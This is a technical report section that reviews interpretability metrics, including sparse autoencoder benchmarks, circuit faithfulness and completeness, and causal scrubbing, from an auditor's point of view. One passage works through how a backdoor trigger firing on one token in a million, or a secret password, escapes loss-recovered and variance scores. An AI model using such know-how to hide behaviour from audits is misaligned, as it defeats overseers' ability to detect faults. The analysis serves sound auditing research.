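*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven kinds on eight measures, including loss recovered. Another measure is how well single features match known concepts, such as a person's profession. A third is whether editing features can change one fact without changing others, for example by changing a model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan while its answer for which language Parisians speak remains French.

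Loss recovered did not reliably predict the other results. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must produce a usable reconstruction from just the first part of their dictionary, did best on five of the eight measures within the usual range of active features, although several other kinds had higher loss recovered. Enlarging the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally raised loss recovered but also worsened absorption, so more features failed to activate on inputs they seemed to cover. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient.

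The tests of usefulness also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of SAEBench's tests and recommends abandoning two. Both are among the five on which Matryoshka autoencoders did best. These two tests delete the features most associated with a concept and check whether a classifier loses that concept and nothing else. When the tests deleted 500 features, scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. On artificial data, one of the tests ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

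Chanin also compared four variants of the same design, training each three times from different random starting values. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. For many of the others, the variant that scored best depended on the starting values. Some of the disagreement between loss recovered and usefulness could therefore be noise in the usefulness scores.

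Noise can't explain all of it, because the same pattern appears when the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 features, with a more realistic structure than Korznikov and colleagues used. For example, a "golden retriever" feature could be active only when a "dog" feature was. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the true features best despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which pick features one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly.

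Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more. Matching pursuit explained more variance but recovered the true features less well, apparently because it used accidental overlaps to improve the reconstruction. The autoencoder with the highest variance explained was one of the worst at recovering the true features.

Reconstruction error is the most repeatable measure in Chanin's audit, so somebody who measures it again will get nearly the same number. This makes it attractive as a target, but none of these studies tests whether people miss fewer faults when they use an autoencoder with a higher score.

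### A behaviour on one token in a million

Suppose a network has a hidden trigger that fires on one token in a million, and the explanation misses it. Each time the trigger fires, the network's loss on the next token is 10 nats higher with reconstructed activations than with the original ones, so it gives that token a probability about 22,000 times lower. This raises the average loss by 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001 nats. With an original loss of 3.0, a substituted loss of 3.3 before this increase, and a zero-ablation baseline of 9.0, loss recovered falls from 95% to 94.9998%.

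A score of 95% leaves 0.3 nats unexplained, enough for 30,000 triggers of this kind, and a score of 99.9% leaves enough for 600. Ruling out even one would require a score above 99.9998%, and that might not suffice, because a slightly better prediction elsewhere could offset the added loss.

Variance explained is no more sensitive. If missing the trigger adds a squared error as large as the total variance on one token in a million, the score falls by 0.0001 percentage points. The score would fall by a full point only if the missing part of the activations were about 100 times as large as a typical deviation from the average. Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 activations, and a sample of that size has a 78% chance of containing no token on which the trigger fires.

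Missing the trigger could even improve loss recovered. The calculation assumes that the text continues as the triggered network predicts. If the trigger instead makes the network produce something harmful while the evaluation text continues normally, the original network predicts the next token badly, and a substituted network that misses the trigger predicts it better. To avoid rewarding this mistake, researchers can compare the substituted network's predictions with the original network's instead of with the text. Gao and colleagues did so using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical and positive otherwise. But averaging the divergence over ordinary text would still hide a rare trigger.

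Neither formula requires ordinary text, so an auditor could compute the same scores on chosen inputs. This would also be closer to Sharkey and colleagues' standard for understanding a network, which includes predicting its behaviour on arbitrary inputs. The table shows how the loss recovered changes as the trigger becomes more common in the sample, with all other numbers held fixed.

| Tokens on which the trigger fires | Increase in average loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
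|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 94.9998% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 94.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 93.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 78% |
| All | 10 | −72% |

An auditor who knows the trigger can use the score to see the gap in the explanation immediately. But that auditor can also find the fault without the explanation, by running the network on the trigger. The score is still useful for checking whether the explanation accounts for a known fault.

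Chosen inputs also help with behaviour that is rare in ordinary text but belongs to a category an auditor would think of, such as questions about drug doses. But the category has to be narrow, because even if the trigger fires on one token in 100, which is 10,000 times its usual rate, the score falls by less than two points. An auditor could easily mistake that for a normal difference between two samples of text.

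If the trigger is a secret password, the auditor has no way to know which inputs to choose. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters. Choosing inputs for a completeness measure is then as hard as choosing tests for a program, and a high score on the chosen inputs doesn't show how well the network is understood on inputs that nobody thought of.

Looking at individual tokens would work better than averaging. The auditor could sort the tokens by how much the reconstruction changes the network's predictions and read the ones with the largest changes. A sample of three million tokens has a 95% chance of containing at least one on which the trigger fires, and a change of 10 nats should put that token near the top of the list. The auditor might still have to look through many ordinary reconstruction errors to find it, and sorting won't help if the password never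 appears in the sample.

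## How much of one behaviour a circuit accounts for

Processing ordinary text involves thousands of behaviours at once, so researchers often study one at a time. They choose prompts that trigger the behaviour, look for the circuit responsible, and measure how well that circuit reproduces the behaviour when they ablate the rest of the network. The score is easier to interpret than an average over all text. But it depends heavily on the method of ablation, and a circuit can score 100% while leaving out parts that the network uses.

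### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small predicts the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Over many such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

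The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of all heads outside it with their averages over similar sentences that contain three different names. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but not which name occurs twice.

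A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. If F(M) and F(C) are the average logit differences of the model and the circuit, the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

This figure doesn't cover the whole model, because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the layers of ordinary neurons running. The model can't do the task if all of those layers after the first are ablated. The logit difference also compares only two names, so a circuit could give both a tiny probability and still score 100%. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a language model can reproduce the full model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. A score based on a few likely words may therefore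 be high even if the circuit omits most of the computation.

### Backup paths and completeness

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over.

A smaller example shows why this is a problem for faithfulness. Suppose a network has two paths, A and B, and either can produce the right answer alone. The logit difference is 4 if at least one path works and 0 if neither does. A researcher who has found only path A will measure a logit difference of 4 for both the circuit and the whole network, so the circuit will be perfectly faithful even though it omits path B, which is half of the mechanism.

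Wang and colleagues' completeness test can reveal the missing path:

1. Choose some parts of the circuit, and call them K.
2. Remove K from the circuit and measure the performance of what is left, F(C \ K).
3. Remove K from the whole model and measure the performance of what is left, F(M \ K).
4. Calculate the incompleteness score, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|.

A circuit is complete if this score is small for every possible choice of K.

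| Circuit | Parts removed | Circuit without them | Model without them | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A | A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A and B produced something harmful, a developer who trusted the faithfulness score might delete A and find that the behaviour continued unchanged.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Removing path A while path B remains changes nothing, so A would wrongly fail a simple test of whether it is necessary. Wang and colleagues instead require that for each part v there is some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. If K is path B, removing A as well lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, so A passes.

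Every part of the indirect object circuit passed with a score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Completeness was harder to establish, because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random sets of heads, or all heads with the same role, gave small incompleteness scores. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case by adding one part to K at a time, they found scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference.

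"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and some of the heads that work against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, or about 97% of the model's performance, compared with 87% for the full circuit. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was clearly less complete, so choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

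Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a completeness test that takes less computation. They remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how much of the performance remains. If the circuit is complete, none should. This tests only one K, the entire circuit. It would reveal path B in the example above, but it can miss a backup that depends on part of the circuit. Suppose A and B both need an earlier step E, and the researcher has found E and A. Removing E and A also disables B, so the circuit looks complete even though B is missing from it.

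Marks and colleagues built their circuits from sparse autoencoder features. About 100 features and reconstruction errors accounted for most of a small model's performance at matching verbs to their subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for the same share. But to limit how many features people had to label, they studied in detail a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of only 21%. A circuit can therefore account for much more of a behaviour than anyone has explained.

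Incomplete explanations can still help researchers find faults. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model rules out a name because it is repeated, it should fail when both names are repeated. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the model made almost no errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but they got the idea for the test from the description of what the heads do and would not have got it from the 87% figure.

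### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies of this kind and found that no two used exactly the same method of ablation. They then scored the indirect object circuit again with small changes to the method:

- Ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. In the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median was well over 100%.
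- Using activations from one other sentence instead of an average generally lowered it.
- Ablating at every position in the text, instead of respecting the positions at which the circuit uses each head, lowered it.
- Sentences that mention the right answer second ("When John and Mary") scored higher than those that mention it first.

A score over 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, so it doesn't describe the model accurately either.

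The score even depends on whether the researcher averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If the researcher instead calculates a percentage for each prompt and then averages, the score is (75% + 200%)/2, or about 138%. The circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt, but it scores 100% by the first method because its errors cancel.

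Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the real circuit, which matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it. Barez and colleagues point to a newer measure that stays between 0 and 1, but an auditor would still need to see how the scores vary between prompts.

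Some of these choices have no right answer, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Setting activations to zero destroys information that all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the parts that work this out. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny networks built from known programs. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss parts of the true circuits, but the methods recovered those circuits perfectly when the researchers defined them by the same kind of ablation as the search used.

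### A benchmark with fixed choices

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) settled many of these choices in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits. It pairs every prompt with a fixed alternative prompt that supplies the activations for ablation. Like Marks and colleagues, they define faithfulness in the same way as loss recovered:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Each method must produce circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The benchmark's circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f over all sizes, and its circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − f|. If f is 0.5 for half of the sizes and 1.5 for the other half, CPR is 1, which looks perfect, but CMD is 0.5.

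CMD suits an auditor better than CPR because it penalises circuits that outperform the model. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one method had a CPR of 3.2 on the indirect object task in Gemma 2. Its circuits favoured the right answer about three times as strongly as the model did, so they scored highly but described the model poorly. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD also penalises methods for correctly finding parts that work against the right answer. Small circuits that include those parts perform badly, even though the parts belong in a full explanation.

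On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, while several methods found circuits with a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03. A method that does well on one task does not always do well on another. One of the methods that Arad and colleagues compared had a CMD of 0.01 for indirect objects in Llama 3.1 but 0.45 for simple multiple-choice questions in the same model. An older method had a CMD of 0.09 on those multiple-choice questions.

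A low CMD also doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked whether each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and their random rankings scored 0.44. The method that replaces each connection's activation in turn and measures the effect had the best CMD on GPT-2 small, but it scored only 0.28 on this test. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time can miss how they work together. The two results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat a good match in behaviour as proof that a method has found the mechanism.

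Even when the ablation method is fixed, a circuit's score can depend on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on a GPT-2 circuit found using sentences about two people. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. This is an extreme case, because the search method did badly even on the kind of sentence used for the search. Still, a score for "indirect object identification" applies only to the set of templates it was measured on.

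### Hypothesis tests on published circuits

No obvious threshold separates a good faithfulness score from a bad one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests that a circuit either passes or fails. Shi and colleagues define three strict ones:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better than the other.
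- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network is unrelated to that of the whole model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing most connections that the researchers had added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier studies:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
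| Two circuits built from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing an end year after the start year) | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues found that every part of their circuit mattered, but they tested heads instead of connections, and they allowed for backups by removing other parts first. Shi and colleagues' minimality test removes one connection at a time, so path A in the two-path example would count as unnecessary.

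The circuits were still far better than chance. Those for indirect objects and greater-than were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the model. A circuit will fail the equivalence test for a difference as minor as doing very slightly worse than the model on every prompt, but it will pass if it does much better on half of the prompts and much worse on the other half.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference. Almost any circuit would pass with few enough prompts, so an auditor would need to know how many the researchers used.

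### Several explanations for the same network

More than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network removed.

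They then looked for ways to describe each circuit as a series of logical steps. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1. If we treat any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If we raise the threshold to 1.5, it computes "and". Méloux and colleagues accepted a description only if its steps stayed consistent with the activations from layer to layer. An average of 536 descriptions per circuit met this condition.

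Starting from the algorithm didn't single out one explanation. Researchers took two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searched the network for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. To check a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, then compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

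As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues concede that these networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem of multiple valid descriptions disappears in larger networks should show why.

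Stricter tests would remove some of the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit give the right outputs, which is a form of faithfulness. In the two-path example, A alone, B alone and the two together are all faithful, but only the two together are complete. But completeness can't decide between two descriptions of the same circuit, because it concerns which parts belong to the circuit, not what they do. Preferring the simplest description did not single out one explanation in these experiments either.

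### What a percentage means without a unique explanation

Suppose 85 researchers each found a different one of the 85 circuits. All of them could truthfully report 100%, because each circuit can produce the behaviour by itself. The percentage measures how much of the behaviour a circuit can reproduce, not how much of the network's actual mechanism a researcher has found, and scores for different circuits can't be added together.

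Méloux and colleagues point out that several valid explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control the network. For a network that computes "exclusive or", it hardly matters which of the 85 circuits we use for prediction, because there are only four possible inputs (apart from a little noise) and every circuit gives the right answer on all of them. But a language model can receive an unlimited variety of prompts, so two circuits that agree with the model on every tested prompt may disagree on a new one, where at least one of them must be wrong.

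An auditor could ask for several circuits that pass the same tests, search for prompts on which they disagree, and run the model on those prompts. Conclusions that hold for all the circuits are safer than those that depend on one. Claims that nothing outside a circuit contributes to the behaviour are the least safe, because another valid circuit may use the parts that the first leaves out.

### Scores for attribution graphs

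Many recent circuits describe a model's response to a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replace a language model's layers of ordinary neurons with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. The resulting attribution graph shows how strongly the input tokens and active features affect each other and the output. Graphs made with *circuit-tracer*, a public tool, also include error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

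Two scores measure how much of the graph avoids the error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, averaged over nodes with more weight for those that affect the output more. (This is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness.)

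The completeness and replacement scores can differ widely. Suppose the graph is a chain of ten steps, and at each step 95% of the influence comes from the previous feature or token and 5% from an error node. The completeness score is 95%, but the replacement score is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, because the errors accumulate along the chain. An auditor who wants to follow the model's reasoning from the prompt to the answer should look at the replacement score.

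Like variance explained, both scores don't depend on whether anyone has described the features. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a project that labels these graphs automatically, therefore reports the share of labelled features separately. It also acknowledges that it doesn't model how attention routes information, so a graph can score well and still leave a large part of the computation unexplained. Each graph covers only one prompt, so a high score isn't evidence about how the model handles a different one.

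### The framework of Barez and colleagues

Since no single score is enough, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting five kinds of evidence:

| Dimension | What researchers check | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a method's importance scores match the real effects of ablation | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for | Behavioural coverage, loss recovered |
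| Stability | Whether the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter | Agreement across random seeds or rewordings |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Performance with only these parts, or without them |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Improvement in predicting outputs or fixing errors |

Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the property listed in this report as sufficiency, under causal validity. Their completeness test, which compares the damaged circuit with the damaged model, is not one of this report's completeness measures.

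The framework can still detect a missing backup. In the two-path example, path A has a sufficiency of 100%, because it produces the full logit difference on its own. Its necessity, the share of performance lost without it, is 0%. Its behavioural coverage, the share of prompts on which ablating it has a meaningful effect, is also 0%. For A and B together, all three figures are 100%. High sufficiency with low necessity is therefore a sign that the explanation may leave out a backup.

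Behavioural coverage counts prompts instead of averaging over them, so large effects on some prompts can't make up for a lack of effect on others. Barez and colleagues recommend examining the prompts that aren't covered, just as programmers use test coverage to find untested code. But the coverage figure depends on how large an effect must be to count. If ablating a circuit lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.4 on every prompt, coverage is 100% with a threshold of 0.5 and 0% with a threshold of 1. Even when coverage is 100%, most of the behaviour may come from outside the circuit.

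Specificity is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on a list of behaviours that includes the target. If ablating the circuit changes the target by 3 and two others by 1 each, specificity is 3/5, or 60%. Leaving one of the others off the list would raise it to 75%, so specificity depends on the choice of list as well as on the circuit.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, that results can vary between tasks, and that measuring everything would be expensive. Human studies are especially slow and costly, but they include debugging utility, the measure closest to an auditor's concerns. It is the share of errors that people fix with an explanation minus the share they fix without one. If people fix 40% of errors with a circuit diagram and 35% without it, the diagram's debugging utility is five percentage points,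 however faithful the circuit is.

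## Causal scrubbing

A circuit's faithfulness score measures whether certain parts of a network can reproduce a behaviour, not whether anyone has correctly described what those parts do. Two researchers who found the same attention heads would get the same score even if one of them had misunderstood every head.

Causal scrubbing tests the descriptions as well. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the main post in a series by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the method. If a component computes what a researcher thinks it does, its activation on one input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input for which that computation gives the same result. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once and measures how much the model's performance falls.

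### What a hypothesis consists of

The researcher first chooses a dataset and a behaviour to explain, usually the model's low loss on that dataset. A hypothesis then has three parts:

- **The model's graph**, a diagram of the model's components and the connections between them.
- **The interpretation graph**, a simpler diagram of the steps the model supposedly carries out. For each step, the researcher states what it computes from the input.
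- **A mapping** from each step of the interpretation to a component of the model. If one step feeds into another, the matching components must be connected too.

The researcher considers components without a matching step unimportant. The researcher may redraw the model's graph, for example by splitting one component into two, as long as the redrawn model gives the same output on every input in the dataset.

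The mapping doesn't specify how a component represents its result. For the spam network, a researcher might propose that neuron 1 computes whether a message contains "prize" or "lunch". This hypothesis puts the "prize" and "lunch" messages in one group and the "invoice" message in another. Causal scrubbing tests only whether neuron 1's activations are interchangeable within each group.

### The algorithm

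1. Pick a random input from the dataset as the reference. Its correct answer will be the standard for the final output.
2. Start at the model's output and look at the components that feed directly into it.
3. For each important component, pick a random input on which the matching step gives the same result as on the reference. Make this the new reference for that component, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for whatever feeds into it.
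4. For the unimportant components, pick any input at random and use their activations on it. Those that feed into the same place share one random input.
5. On reaching the model's input, use the current reference. Then calculate forwards to get the output.
6. Repeat for many references and average the loss.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that takes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether either is. Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). D should be true, so the algorithm may replace it with (8, 0, 4), where D should also be true. The new reference's first number is above 3 but its second isn't, so the algorithm can run A on (4, 9, 1) and B on (7, 2, 5). B's activation now comes from an input whose second number is not above 3, although the original second number was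 6. If the hypothesis is right, D should still be true.

The swaps can go deep. One of Redwood's hypotheses combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's activation with its activation on a random input, rather than with zero or an average, because calling a component unimportant usually means that its activation carries none of the information about the particular input that the behaviour needs. It rarely means that the model never uses the component. An activation from a random input removes that information but is still one the model really produces, whereas an average might not be. Suppose a model gives larger answers whenever one component is at its average. Mean ablation will then make the component look harmful on inputs where the model guesses too low and helpful where it guesses too high, even if the component plays no part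 in the task.

### An example with two bits

Suppose a model receives two random bits, a and b, and outputs a AND b, which is 1 only if both are 1. A researcher proposes that the output depends only on a. To test this, causal scrubbing keeps a and replaces b with its value from a random input.

| a | b | Right answer | Chance of the right answer with b resampled | With everything resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
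| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Average | | | 75% | 62.5% |

A perfect hypothesis would give 100%. The score rescales these figures in the same way as loss recovered, with the fully resampled model as the baseline:

(75 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) = 1/3

The scrubbed model gives the right answer three times out of four, but the hypothesis recovers only a third of the performance.

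Causal scrubbing also catches the first section's false explanation of the spam network, that it ignores "lunch" and subtracts "invoice" from "prize". The corresponding hypothesis is that neuron 1 detects "prize" and neuron 2 detects "invoice". For a "prize" message, the algorithm may therefore replace neuron 2's activation with its activation on any message without "invoice", including "lunch". This changes the score from +1 to 0 half of the time. If the three messages are equally common, the average squared error is 0.5, compared with 1.33 when scores are paired with messages at random. The false explanation recovers about 63% of the performance, while the correct description of both neurons recovers 100%.

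### Balanced parentheses

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the experiments. They studied a three-layer model that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A balanced sequence has as many opening as closing parentheses and never closes one that hasn't been opened. The sequence "())(" meets the first condition but not the second. The model classified 99.99% of randomly generated sequences correctly.

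From earlier work, the researchers believed that two attention heads compare the counts and a third checks the nesting. They first tested this claim, then corrected it and added detail:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Performance recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts, one checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the sequence starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
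| The same, with details of where those two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, with details of how the third head checks each position instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The intact model had a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling its answers gave a loss of 4.30 and an accuracy of 61%.

Correcting a mistake raised the score from 88% to 93%. Adding detail lowered it, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, which gives it more chances to fail. The final score of 72% therefore belongs to the most informative hypothesis in the table.

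Chan and colleagues point out that they could not have learned from the first 88% score that their description of the two heads was incomplete. Sequences that start with ")" often fail the other tests anyway, so the wrong description rarely led to a harmful swap. In another check, when they gave random inputs to an earlier head that was essential under the detailed hypothesis, the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

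### Induction

The second case study was a two-layer language model that could continue repeated text. For example, the name "Dursley" might appear early in a passage as the pieces "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head attends to the piece that followed the first "urs" and predicts "ley".

Chan and colleagues tested the usual explanation of how induction heads work, that a head needs only the current token, the token just before each earlier position, and the token it will copy. Imposing these three limits one at a time recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the performance, respectively. Imposing all three at once recovered 35%, so separate tests alone would have missed how poorly the combined explanation accounts for the model's performance.

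| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| The usual explanation | 35% |
| Also allow for what first-layer heads typically add at the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also let the head match up to three tokens in a row | 76% |
| Also leave four of the first-layer heads intact | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as if they looked only at the current token | 86% |
| Also allow for one head's unusual behaviour near quotation marks and a few common words | 89% |

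The fourth hypothesis has the highest score, but the researchers preferred the fifth because it explains more. The fourth explains less because it exempts four heads from scrubbing without describing what they do.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later commented under Redwood Research's post that this work had shown that induction heads are more complicated than many people claimed. The work is the best evidence that causal scrubbing can correct a widely accepted explanation, although the model was tiny.

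### How to read the percentages

The percentages from the two case studies aren't comparable. In the parentheses study, 0% is the score for shuffling all of the model's answers. In the induction study, it is the score for giving unrelated text to just two attention heads, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Each induction score is a share of that small difference.

Shuffling is also a generous baseline, because a confident model paired with the wrong answers has a higher loss than a model that always predicts the base rate. About 26% of the random sequences of parentheses were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, which would count as 87% recovered. The most detailed hypothesis scored 72%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the scrubbed model still gives confident answers and each mistake adds heavily to its loss.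 But if we use accuracy instead of loss, the same hypothesis recovers only 54%.

Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage "is not very meaningful as a fraction" and use it mainly to compare hypotheses. A few months after publication, Shlegeris said his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but he couldn't say whether explanations with much lower scores were useful or "so wrong as to be basically useless".

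Another researcher worried in the comments that the method is too strict about what counts as a circuit. One of the inventors later replied that a true hypothesis should survive every swap it permits. That is right for a hypothesis meant to be exactly true, but researchers don't expect an explanation of a neural network to be exactly true. Redwood Research admits that it is inconsistent to swap only activations that should be perfectly equivalent, yet accept hypotheses that recover less than 100%.

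### Vague hypotheses

A hypothesis with few details permits few swaps, so it can easily get a high score. The extreme case is a hypothesis that treats the whole model as a single step, which explains nothing about the inside of the model. If a researcher proposes only that the parentheses model computes whether a sequence is balanced, the algorithm may swap the model's output on one balanced sequence for its output on another, and the score is 100%. The same is true of the hypothesis "the model computes a AND b".

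*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), an independent evaluation on small artificial programs, gives a less obvious example. A program compared two numbers by checking whether 1/x was less than 1/y. The hypothesis that it checked whether x was greater than y passed perfectly, since the two checks always agree for positive numbers. A reader could easily mistake this result for confirmation that the program compares x and y directly.

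One of the inventors replied in the comments that the problem is how people interpret the result. A hypothesis with one step makes a claim only about that step's output. If a researcher divides a sorting algorithm into steps, causal scrubbing can show whether the model uses a different algorithm, even one that always gives the same output. The evaluation supports this. It used a program that added four numbers in a fixed order and tested hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. Swapping the first two numbers made no difference, because the program adds them together in one step, but other changes to the order raised the loss.

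An auditor would therefore have to read the hypothesis along with its score. Chan and colleagues considered limiting how much resampling each hypothesis may prevent, but had not worked out the details. Without some such limit, researchers required to report a score could improve it by claiming less in their hypotheses.

### Errors that cancel

Scrubbing compares average losses, so a false hypothesis can pass if the swaps help on some inputs and hurt on others. In another example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a program that should add up a list of numbers always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number is +1 or −1, and the hypothesis is that it doesn't matter.

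| Last number | Resampled as | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | the same | 50% | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. This can happen only because the program makes mistakes. If a model's answers are perfect, as in the AND example, no swap can improve them.

Mechanisms can also cancel each other out. Suppose one component adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, a second subtracts 3, and the rest of the model adds 3. A hypothesis that includes only the first component reproduces the total of 10, even though it omits the second component and the rest of the model.

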